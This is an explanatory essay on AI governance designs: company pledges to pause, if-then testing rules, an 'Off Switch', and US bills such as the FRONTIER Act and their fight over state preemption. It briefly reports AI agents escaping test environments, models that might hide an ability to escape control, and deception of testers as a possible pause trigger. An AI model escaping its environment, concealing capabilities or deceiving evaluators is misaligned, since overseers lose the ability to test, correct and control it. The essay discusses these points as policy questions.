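AI companies made the first such promises voluntarily. OpenAI graded its models' risks from low to critical. It promised to release a model only if safeguards reduced the risk to medium or below, and to develop it further only if they reduced the risk to high or below. Anthropic promised to pause release and development as necessary until it had the right safeguards. Google DeepMind was less definite, and said it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols". By the time Karnofsky wrote, sixteen companies had said they would publish similar frameworks.

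Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also suggested that early versions of these promises include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

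Anthropic's reasoning is much like Karnofsky's escape clause, and it makes sense for a single company. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the most powerful models will come from the others. But a pledge with this exception is weakest when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. California's SB 53 would not solve the problem, because it lets developers weaken their frameworks.

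Some people worried about AI risk think the companies should already have stopped. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the conditions for a pause that a sensible person would have written in 2020. One is an AI that seemed to deceive people or to feign good behaviour. The post argues that models have now met or nearly met all the conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. The list was written in hindsight, so it is not good evidence of what people would have agreed to in 2020. But it identifies a real weakness in promises that companies can revise, which is that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them and then loosen the conditions.

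### Who has to act for the rule to take effect

A law is harder to rewrite than a company policy, especially in the United States, where Congress struggles to pass legislation. A rule that took effect automatically would stay in force unless Congress acted to stop it, but a rule still to be written would need Congress to act at a particularly bad time. How much protection a law gives therefore depends on who must act before the rule applies.

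Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned in October 2026 against writing the wrong rules too early. That July, he had proposed a gradual path to mandatory testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the funding for a similar standards body, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily share their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Once the testing procedure had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the United States.

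The condition here is the quality of the tests, so the rule could become mandatory even if no model had shown a dangerous ability. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Congress would presumably have to make them compulsory, in which case people concerned about AI risk would still need the vote that an if-then commitment is supposed to make unnecessary. Companies would also have some influence over when the condition was met, because they would pay for the testing body and help design its early tests, although Hassabis wants it to develop its own secret tests later.

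Fortune (2026) pointed out that the plan suits an administration that rejects licensing, because it starts voluntarily and keeps the testers at some distance from the government. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus was "thrilled" that Hassabis had endorsed testing before release, but considers it critical that the tests be mandatory and independent (*Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would skip the voluntary stage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants a federal agency that can block models from its first day.

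A House bill comes closer to Amodei's position. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. As MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would set the details by regulation, and developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before first releasing them or after substantially changing them. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, and could get one extension of up to 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

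The June 2026 executive order also mentions 30 days, but leaves participation voluntary. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes him saying the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

The deadline addresses one of the regulation skeptics' main complaints about licensing, that a slow agency can keep a useful product off the market indefinitely. An unfinished review could not hold up a model for more than 60 days. But people concerned about AI risk would get no protection if the agency was too busy to finish a review. The NSA's staffing would therefore matter as much as the text of the law, and a later administration that disliked the reviews could cut the staff without changing the law. A better-funded testing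 programme would make the rule much stronger, so skeptics who supported preparation would have to consider what that preparation would be used for.

The bill would also regulate from the start, by requiring a review of every covered model even if none had yet crossed a tripwire. Only the restrictions would depend on what the NSA found.

### Building the means to stop

A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to build the means to halt AI development before they decide whether to halt it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls this an Off Switch, which would consist of the technology, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The US government, the United Nations Security Council or a coalition of countries might control it.

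Barnett and Scher expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default, and they want a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They accept that too few people agree with them for a halt now, so they ask governments to preserve the option of halting later. An early version might work only inside the United States. Later versions could have several levels, some of which would stop only certain activities or last only a short time.

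Much of the system would depend on tracking computer chips. Barnett and Scher warn, as Marsh does, that chips may become harder to track, so a government that waited until it wanted a halt might no longer be able to enforce one.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities (2025)* describes a "last-minute wake-up", in which world leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has already caused substantial harm. An Off Switch built in advance would be most useful in that situation, because governments would have no time to build one then.

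The designs differ in who has to act and what happens if nobody does.

| Design | What triggers the restriction | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company finds a dangerous ability | The company | Development continues |
| If-then rule in law | A required test finds a dangerous ability | The tester, and then the developer | A model that has tripped the wire stays unreleased, but an untested danger goes unnoticed |
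| Hassabis's standards body | Someone judges the tests effective and robust | Probably Congress | Testing stays voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | A review finds a problem in a covered model | The NSA, within 30 or 60 days | The developer may release the model |
| Off Switch | An authorised body decides to halt | One or more governments | Development continues |

Although the Off Switch does the most to make a halt possible, it does the least to commit anyone to halting. Governments that had built one could still argue for years over whether to use it.

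### A slowdown that nobody has ordered yet

"Pacing the Frontier" (July 28, 2026), the letter from AI company employees that preceded the Institute for Progress's list, made a similar but much less drastic request. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The passage Willison quotes asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories thought society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and improve oversight, according to the text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Zvi also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

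The signatories asked for the tools to carry out a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself, and their letter includes no trigger, test or enforcer. Those omissions probably made it easier for people with different fears to sign, but they leave the hardest decision, when to slow down, to others.

The letter makes Anthropic's change of policy easier to understand. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. If companies believe that restraint will hold only if it is shared, they can consistently weaken their separate promises and ask governments for the means to restrain everyone. This position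 is also convenient for them, because they can keep developing AI until governments provide those means.

Risk skeptics have some reason to accept these tools. Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI would also help against terrorism and the spread of weapons, whatever people think about AI escaping control. A skeptic could fund research into checking how data centres are used without agreeing that anyone should ever close one. If a future government panicked, good verification might let it restrict a few dangerous projects and leave the rest of the industry alone.

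The proposal becomes much less acceptable when it extends from finding chips to controlling research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists possible measures that include banning particular lines of algorithmic research and monitoring researchers' computers to make sure they comply. A regulation skeptic could support counting large data centres and still find this intolerable.

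Regulation skeptics also have good reason to doubt that a government that built an Off Switch would leave it unused. Barnett and Scher openly hope for a halt. The skeptic in the worked example could accept only about a 3.3% risk of binding rules, and a system built by people who want to use it would have trouble staying within that limit. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that the switch could be abused for authoritarian ends. They think careful design and control by several countries would reduce that danger, but they still rate the risk of a harmful, lasting concentration of power as medium in their preferred scenario.

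However, the US government can already restrict models, though crudely, through the export controls it used against Claude Fable 5. A skeptic might prefer a narrower power with a published trigger and a deadline. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, which followed the attack on Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But a new law would reassure skeptics only if it replaced the government's informal powers. If it merely added another power, they would be worse off.

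### Choosing the trigger

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024)* would have countries agree in advance to stop when AI came too close to escaping human control. It leaves the definition of "too close" to those countries' AI safety institutes. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this postponed the crucial part of the solution. That objection is stronger two years later, because the White House has interfered with CAISI, and a trigger that depended on CAISI's judgment would depend on the White House too.

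On LessWrong, a commenter on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there". The usual answer is to leave a buffer, but people would disagree about how wide to make it. In the worked example, the concerned person would accept about five more percentage points of false alarms to detect one more percentage point of real dangers, while the skeptic would accept only a quarter of a point. So they could both sign a conditional rule and then argue about the pass mark, much as they now argue about whether to have a rule at all.

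A more specific trigger leaves less to dispute. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six abilities that might deserve commitments in advance. Other researchers have suggested a blueprint that matches conditions, such as a particular ability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policies. Transformer compared this blueprint to if-then commitments. Legislators could write one narrow rule at a time, so that skeptics could reject the triggers they found too speculative.

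Of these designs, a legal version of Karnofsky's weapons rule has the best chance of satisfying both camps. Nearly everyone wants to prevent the harm it targets, and a skeptic who doubts that AI will ever give competent advice on weapons should expect the rule to impose little burden. Congress would have to name an independent tester, fund it properly and set a deadline for each review, as the American AI Security Act does. It would also have to decide whether a model could be released if the tester missed the deadline. One compromise would be to allow release by default unless early results suggested that the model was near the tripwire.

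Hassabis's plan could win over skeptics while it is voluntary, but the dispute would resume when someone has to declare the tests good enough. Under The Off Switch and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, it would resume when someone has to decide whether to slow down. Both could still be worth supporting, because a promise to stop means little if nobody knows how to stop, but they can't assure people worried about AI risk that anyone will stop.

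Loss of control is the hardest danger to write a trigger for. Evaluators have no accepted test that shows a model would escape human control, and a model that could escape might also be able to hide that ability. The concerned would want suspicious behaviour, such as deceiving testers, to trigger the rule. Many risk skeptics would call that behaviour an ordinary software fault. A weapons rule would not settle that argument, which matters most to many of the concerned.

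## Has the agreement survived in legislation?

A weapons rule with a legal trigger would have to pass Congress, where both parties already agree on much milder measures. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would write the National AI Research Resource into law, Roll Call reported. The resource is a pilot programme that gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, fears that without it, advanced AI research might happen only privately at large companies.

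The committee also unanimously approved most of the other bills on its list, including the one to put CAISI into law. Others would create a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems and voluntary guidance on documenting models, but none of these bills would require AI companies to do anything.

One dispute was over gathering information. The committee was considering a bill to improve measurement of data centres' energy and water use, and Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted it to cover effects on nearby communities as well. She said the Republican majority threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered her amendment, so she didn't. The committee's chairman replied that he encouraged debate, but Roll Call reported no reason for the objection. Better figures could help people who want to restrict data centres, so members may have been thinking about how opponents would use them.

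### The price of federal capacity

The same lawmakers disagree about preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. People in every state use the same AI models, so one strict state can in effect set rules for the whole country. Skeptics who block regulation in Washington can still see it passed in California. The White House makes a similar point in its framework for legislation. According to Biometric Update, the administration calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and wants to stop states from regulating it, though they could still enforce general child-protection laws.

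Regulation skeptics therefore ask for preemption of state rules in return for supporting federal capacity. They may accept a testing office and a national disclosure law if these replace fifty possible sets of state rules, but not if they are added to them. The skeptic in the worked example would withdraw support over even a small risk of binding rules, and a federal law that leaves states free to regulate does not reduce the risk that states will impose them.

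Opponents reply that preemption removes the options that preparation is supposed to preserve. States have passed laws on frontier models while bills in Congress have stalled. If Congress displaced those laws and a later administration didn't enforce the federal replacement, states could not fill the gap. Even a three-year freeze is long when the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months.

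For the concerned person in the example, preemption could mean trading binding rules for preparation. That person should refuse the trade if the states had more than about a 37% chance of passing strong rules, assuming state rules would work as well as federal ones. Winter and Bullock take a position between the two sides, since they would keep state transparency laws only until Congress replaces them.

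### From a moratorium to a trade

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws without setting federal safety rules in their place. They put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into that year's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

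Soon after the 99–1 vote, Trump openly pressed for preemption, and IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* suggested that his support might win over some earlier opponents. He had also drafted an executive order that described the patchwork of state laws as "cumbersome" and included plans for a Justice Department task force to resist them. The vote is better evidence that senators opposed a long ban with nothing in return than that they opposed every form of preemption.

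The administration has also fought individual state bills. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowing whistleblowers to sue. Winter and Bullock recommend duties of this kind, and a state House committee approved the bill without dissent. But in February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. It is unclear from the quoted words whether officials objected to disclosure itself or only to a state requiring it.

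The Great American AI Act, a draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, offered a trade. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that news of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities moved her to join him.

For three years, the draft would bar states from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo an audit every six months and report serious incidents. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call notes that the text does not distinguish between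 federalizing a law and preempting it.

Within hours, the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

Several opponents wanted federal rules but thought the draft preempted too much state law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it would turn a floor for state AI law into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it preempts. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said it would applaud serious regulation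 but would not accept limits on states' power to protect workers, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

In a June 16 letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would "weaponize" the freeze in court. This is plausible because the boundary between building a model and using it is unclear. If a state banned chatbots from posing as doctors, for example, it would be regulating what the product does. But a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development.

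### What the FRONTIER Act would do

According to Saxena, Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills because it might have had to go through up to eight House committees. One of the bills, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23, contains a revised version of the draft's rules for frontier developers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties in three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model it releases and notify the Commerce Department of a serious incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.

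The second tier covers developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had. They would also have to register with the department before developing or operating a frontier model. The third tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. They would need a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate.

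The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Verifiers would therefore have to make the kind of estimate on which the two sides in FRI's exercise differed more than a hundredfold. Given the same test results, a verifier who thought like the median skeptic might approve a model that one who thought like the median concerned participant would reject. Companies would choose their own verifiers and would have a reason to pick optimistic ones. The department could discourage this by revoking the licences of verifiers who approve unsafe models.

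A company could reject a verifier's recommendations, but it would have to explain within 14 days what it intended to do. A verifier who saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. This power goes well beyond preparedness, yet three of the bill's six original sponsors are Republicans.

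Regulation skeptics would get some protection in return. This procedure would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Londoño asked Congress for something similar, a narrow legal power to replace informal pressure. But the procedure might not have helped Anthropic much in June. The government could have avoided it by saying that it was responding to a lesser security threat. If the government had used the procedure, Anthropic would have received written reasons and could have asked the department for a hearing. But no court could hear an ordinary challenge to a provisional order until a final order followed, and the Fable suspension lasted only 18 days.

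The bill also has gaps that should worry people concerned about AI risk. The department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if a cheaper training method produced a dangerous model below them, Congress would have to pass another law. Winter and Bullock proposed updatable definitions to avoid this problem. And because the tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, a laboratory that spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would be exempt from the framework and audit requirements. It would still have to report incidents, but it could be well placed to make the secret progress that the joint essay urged governments to watch for.

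The draft would have frozen all state laws on AI development for three years. The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives covers only risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but has no end date. Much of the state legislation on frontier models deals with those subjects. The bill forbids "new substantive obligations" but does not specify whether a state law already in force counts as new, so it is unclear whether California's SB 53 would survive.

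Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the bill's remaining preemption and its lack of a whistleblower channel. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, but the bill would not protect employees from retaliation for doing so.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) collects the sponsors' different reasons for supporting the bill. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it would leave startups alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to the OpenAI model that had just escaped its test environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "only the first step". As Sunstein would expect, a bill can pass without a shared reason, but skeptics who fear a ratchet will notice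 that Subramanyam already wants to go further.

By November, the bill had 11 cosponsors, according to Crowell & Moring. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month and a vote on a recombined package in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to two committees on the day it was introduced.

### Trahan's rewrite and the midterms

After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Politico reported that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The table compares the three versions, using the reported changes for the last.

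| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's rewrite, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating AI development | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Only those less strict than the federal law |
| Duration | Three years, unless renewed | No end date | Not reported |
| Outside review | Every six months | Yearly audits, plus six-monthly reviews for the largest developers | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
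| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | Wider reporting; deadline not reported |
| Backed by both authors? | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

Trahan's version would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so states could add stricter ones. That would answer Carson's complaint but take away most of what regulation skeptics would gain, because a company would have to comply with the federal law and with anything California or New York added to it.

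The other main change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. In September, Narayanan called this a promising target for regulation, and the *AI 2027* team has worried about it for longer. Trahan would not limit the research but would require disclosure and audits, which both Narayanan and the *AI 2027* team could plausibly support.

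The election has made it easier for Democrats to refuse the June trade, but they would still need Republicans to enact a replacement. Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own, but they need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and they also need Trump's signature. His administration wants preemption and opposed a disclosure bill in Utah. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee before the election, has said he wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety, but also a federal standard that deals with the patchwork of state laws.

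Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won six more governorships and full control of six more state governments, so more states may legislate on AI. That makes federal preemption more valuable to companies and a greater loss to people concerned about AI risk.

Cruz's Democratic counterpart, Maria Cantwell, could now chair the committee. Earlier in 2026, she co-sponsored a Republican bill to put CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. In October, she published a framework that would have NIST set standards for frontier models. Government and independent testers would examine the models continuously, and auditors would verify that developers had met the standards before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk. Developers would also have to disclose serious risks and report incidents. Cantwell has not yet written a bill or decided on penalties.

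A regulation skeptic could cite Cantwell as an example of the ratchet, since she moved from voluntary standards to compulsory ones within a year. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) links the change to safety concerns that had grown over the preceding months. Her framework also mentions AI agents that escape secure test environments, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. She may therefore have changed her mind because of new evidence, as supporters of preparedness hope legislators will, but that won't reassure a skeptic who thinks the new rules are bad.

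Members of both parties still cooperate on building expertise. In November, a group of House members started the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It has more than two dozen members, who plan to help write AI bills. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they will use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress. The caucus is a small preparedness programme within Congress, and it probably helps that members can join without agreeing on preemption.

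Larger plans have met resistance that has little to do with AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee similar to the one Marsh proposes, but he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

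Congress also had its own scientific advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it stopped funding in the mid-1990s. Obernolte and four Democrats want to revive the office. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* notes that similar bills failed in earlier Congresses and that the new bill specifies no funding, although the most recent request was for only $6 million.

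### Whom is the compromise for?

Most Americans say they want more regulation than this. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, which Hendrix cites, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Regulation skeptics therefore seem to be a minority even among Republicans.

But this question measures how much regulation people want, not what kind. Someone who answered "too little" might be satisfied with a disclosure law or want a ban on superintelligence. The November exit poll shows that many voters care about AI and data centres but not which rules they favour. The British polling from 2025 is more specific, because it found overwhelming support for a binding rule that would require approval before training.

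None of these polls asked respondents to compare testing, disclosure and binding rules. To test support for the preparedness compromise, a pollster would have to describe all three and ask whether respondents would accept testing and disclosure now if binding rules had to wait. The existing results suggest that most Americans want more regulation, but not that they would reject preparedness as a first step.

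The compromise is therefore mainly a way to win the consent of people who can block a law. They include the president, any 41 senators and the leaders of congressional committees. A voluntary testing programme also needs companies to cooperate. Many people in these positions are regulation skeptics or have to satisfy some. If voters who want regulation keep electing people who agree with them, the skeptics' consent will become less necessary, and people concerned about AI risk will have less reason to accept preemption in return.

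The majority for regulation may split, though, because voters who agree that the government has done too little can still disagree about what it should do next. Some of them probably worry more about jobs, children using chatbots or electricity bills than about catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act would do little about those concerns.

Even voters who want strict rules need some of what preparedness offers, because someone has to judge whether companies have followed the rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem unsure that enough people are qualified to do this. The bill would not require the largest developers to hire a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one able to take a client. Government auditors would also report to Congress every year on whether there were enough verifiers to meet demand.
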